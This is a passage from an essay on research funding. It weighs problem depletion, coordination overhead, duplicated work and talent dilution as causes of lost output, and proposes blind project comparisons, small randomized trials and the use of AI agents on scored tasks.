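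Researchers also leave crowded fields without being directed to. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015), a second study of the Soviet mathematicians who came to America, found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. It connects these moves with diminishing returns in particular areas of research. This is some evidence that switching costs don't stop researchers from leaving a field when the reason is strong enough, at least in a subject that needs little equipment. Moving did not fully protect the American mathematicians, since those whose work had overlapped most with Soviet research still lost output.

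A funder can unintentionally discourage such moves by renewing grants only for work on the agenda where the researcher started. People will then stay after they have stopped believing in it. Letting grant holders take their remaining money to another agenda would cost the funder little and would show where informed people think the better problems are. Some will follow fashion, so their choices are not conclusive evidence.

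Established researchers, rather than a lack of money, may be keeping outsiders away from the second agenda. Myers cites research finding that people from neighbouring fields move in after a scientist's untimely death, possibly because they face less competition or fewer gatekeepers. If the same few people review every proposal in a small agenda, ten new positions may go to their students, so the funder would recruit from a much narrower pool than it intended. Reviewers from outside the agenda would reduce this risk.

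### Choosing and training researchers better

If talent dilution is the cause and both agendas draw on the same pool of researchers, the money does more if the funder spends it on choosing and training researchers better than if it moves the money between agendas. The gain from choosing better may be very large. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated this gain from a survey of professors at about 150 American universities and other institutions. The survey offered hypothetical trades, such as a lower salary in return for more research money or fewer administrative duties. A professor who would give up a lot of pay for research money presumably expects to achieve a lot with it, so the answers can be used to infer how productive professors believe they are.

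These beliefs differ widely. Within a major field, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio is about 29 within narrower fields and after adjusting for other differences. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that total output would rise by about 160 per cent, with no increase in the budget, if funding and time went to the people who could use them best. Budgets would have to grow by roughly 40 per cent to get the same rise with money distributed as it is now.

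They describe these figures as plausible upper bounds. The trades were hypothetical, people may be wrong about their own ability, and someone may be productive because of past grants and a good laboratory rather than talent. The present distribution is also far from random. The correlation between the resources people have and those they would have under the best allocation was generally between 0.4 and 0.8.

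In the comparison between fields, differences in how well they distributed their resources explained more of the gap in output than differences in the number of researchers, their productivity or their funding. If each field distributed its resources efficiently, the gaps would shrink by 20 to 50 per cent. An agenda can therefore look unproductive because its money goes to the wrong researchers, and a funder that moved the money elsewhere would abandon good problems.

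It is hard to identify which researchers should get the money. According to the July version of the study, the gap between what researchers have and what they ought to have is often significant and difficult to predict. A funder therefore cannot simply give more to people with some visible characteristic, but it can watch people work. In the Pareto pool, the average researcher produces 2 results. If the funder hired 20 people at random for six months and their work showed perfectly who was better, keeping the best half would raise the average to about 2.8. Six months of real research is an imperfect test, so the gain would be smaller, and the funder would have to pay for ten people it then let go.

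Administrative work is a smaller but simpler target. In the same survey, the median researcher would give up $68 for one hour less of it, but only ten cents for an extra dollar of research funding. So an assistant who saves a researcher an hour for $40 may be worth more to that researcher than another $40 in grant funding, which the median researcher values at $4. These figures measure what researchers want, which is only indirect evidence of what they would discover.

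If the newcomers are able but poorly supervised, the funder should pay for mentoring. Suppose an agenda has 20 experienced researchers and 40 newcomers, and each experienced researcher gives five more hours of a 40-hour week to mentoring. If each experienced researcher now produces 1.2 results a year, the agenda loses three results a year. The newcomers make up for that loss if each produces 0.075 more results a year, a modest improvement for someone who now produces 0.6.

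Moving the least experienced people to another agenda would make a mentoring shortage worse, because they would lose their current supervisors and join a small group where 20 people have to teach ten newcomers. A funder that moves money for some other reason should send at least one or two experienced researchers with them, even though experienced people lose more by switching.

### Smaller teams and AI agents

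The strongest experimental support for splitting a large group comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments with teams of AI agents. Those agents were competing for a single best score, so no one had to combine their work. Human groups that build something together should expect a smaller gain from splitting.

How the funder splits the group matters as much as the size of the teams. Researchers trained by the same supervisor may drift towards the same methods even in separate teams, as identical agents did, though probably less strongly. The funder should therefore give each team a different set of problems. It should also name one person to decide each question that affects both teams, and give each team its own budget, because two teams that share a budget will keep meeting to divide it.

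A funder can also keep its human staff unchanged and buy labour from AI agents. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study cost about $22.50 an hour, and their full run cost about as much as six weeks' salary for a researcher paid $150,000 a year. Adding copies of an agent does not dilute talent, and an agent has no career or favourite subject to give up when it switches research agendas.

The saving from using agents depends on whether the agenda has a trustworthy way to score results. If it does, people can hand over the well-defined tasks and spend their time on problems that need judgement. If it doesn't, experienced researchers may spend as much time checking the agents' claims as they used to spend in meetings. Agents are also a poor answer to depletion, because they try the available methods sooner and an agenda short of good problems runs out of them faster.

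The funder may still learn something about depletion from agents. If an agenda has a scored task, the funder can have the same agents spend a month on its remaining problems and a month on those of the second agenda. Rapid progress on both would suggest that the first agenda has more left than its staff believed. Little progress on the first could mean that it is depleted, or only that its remaining problems are the kind agents do badly.

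### When the cause is unknown

Often the funder will not have the data to separate the causes and cannot collect them before the next round of grants. Its easiest option is to ask the leads of the larger agenda which ten projects they would drop if they lost ten positions, and the leads of the smaller one which ten they would add if they gained ten. A panel then rates the 20 proposals without knowing which list each came from. In the depletion example, the ten dropped projects are worth 18 points and the ten added ones are worth 40, a difference that a competent panel might well notice. If the panel rates the two lists about equally, problem depletion is not a reason to move the money.

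Leads who fear a cut may name good projects as the ones they would have to abandon. The funder can guard against this by asking them to rank all their current projects some months before it mentions money.

A small trial can also test the other causes. Suppose the funder asks for volunteers among the 60 and chooses ten by lot. Five join the smaller agenda. The other five stay but form a separate team, with its own problems and no duty to attend the larger group's meetings. The earlier table's assumptions give the following output per person, compared with what the same people produced before.

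| Only cause at work | Five who move | Five who stay in a separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Problem depletion | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| Coordination overhead | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Duplicated work | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Talent dilution, one shared pool | no change | no change |

If the people who move improve much more than those who stay, depletion is the most likely cause. If the separate team does at least as well, the funder can probably recover the lost output without changing the research agenda. If neither group improves, the funder should check that both had enough computing power and access to models, and then look at hiring.

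The depletion figures show why the funder can't treat the improvement in the movers' work as the field's net gain. Each mover now works on better problems, but the 20 people already on the smaller agenda lose some of what the movers gain, because 25 people now share its best problems. The blind comparison of projects is better for estimating the net gain, and the trial is better for finding its cause.

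Five people per group is also very few. If one person's yearly output typically varies by half its average, the average for five people has a standard error of about 22 per cent. Even the difference between 2.0 and 1.1 would then be less than two standard errors. A single trial can therefore only make an explanation more or less likely, and the funder should read the result together with time logs and the list of current projects. Repeating the trial with ten new people would help more than extending it for the same ten.

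Such a trial can hide depletion because the five who move may do badly in their first year while they learn the new subject. The funder should count their output only from the second year, or prefer volunteers who have already worked on something close to the second agenda. It should also tell everyone in advance how it will judge the work. Otherwise the five who move may publish small, quick results to justify the decision.

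The trial is worth running only if the funder can undo it, but a gap in funding does harm that later money may not repair. Tham (2020, *Science, Interrupted*) studied laboratories whose NIH grants were delayed at renewal. Over the two years around the delay, these laboratories cut spending by more than 20 per cent in an average month and by more than 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less.

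People who lose their pay look for other jobs, and a dispersed team does not re-form when its grant is restored. The funder should therefore guarantee the ten their old positions for a fixed period, say two years, and pay for the trial from new money or vacant positions. If it has to take money from existing teams, it should start with those that have another source of funding. It can then enlarge the second agenda a few positions at a time, and stop when a blind panel no longer rates the projects the funder would add above those it would give up.
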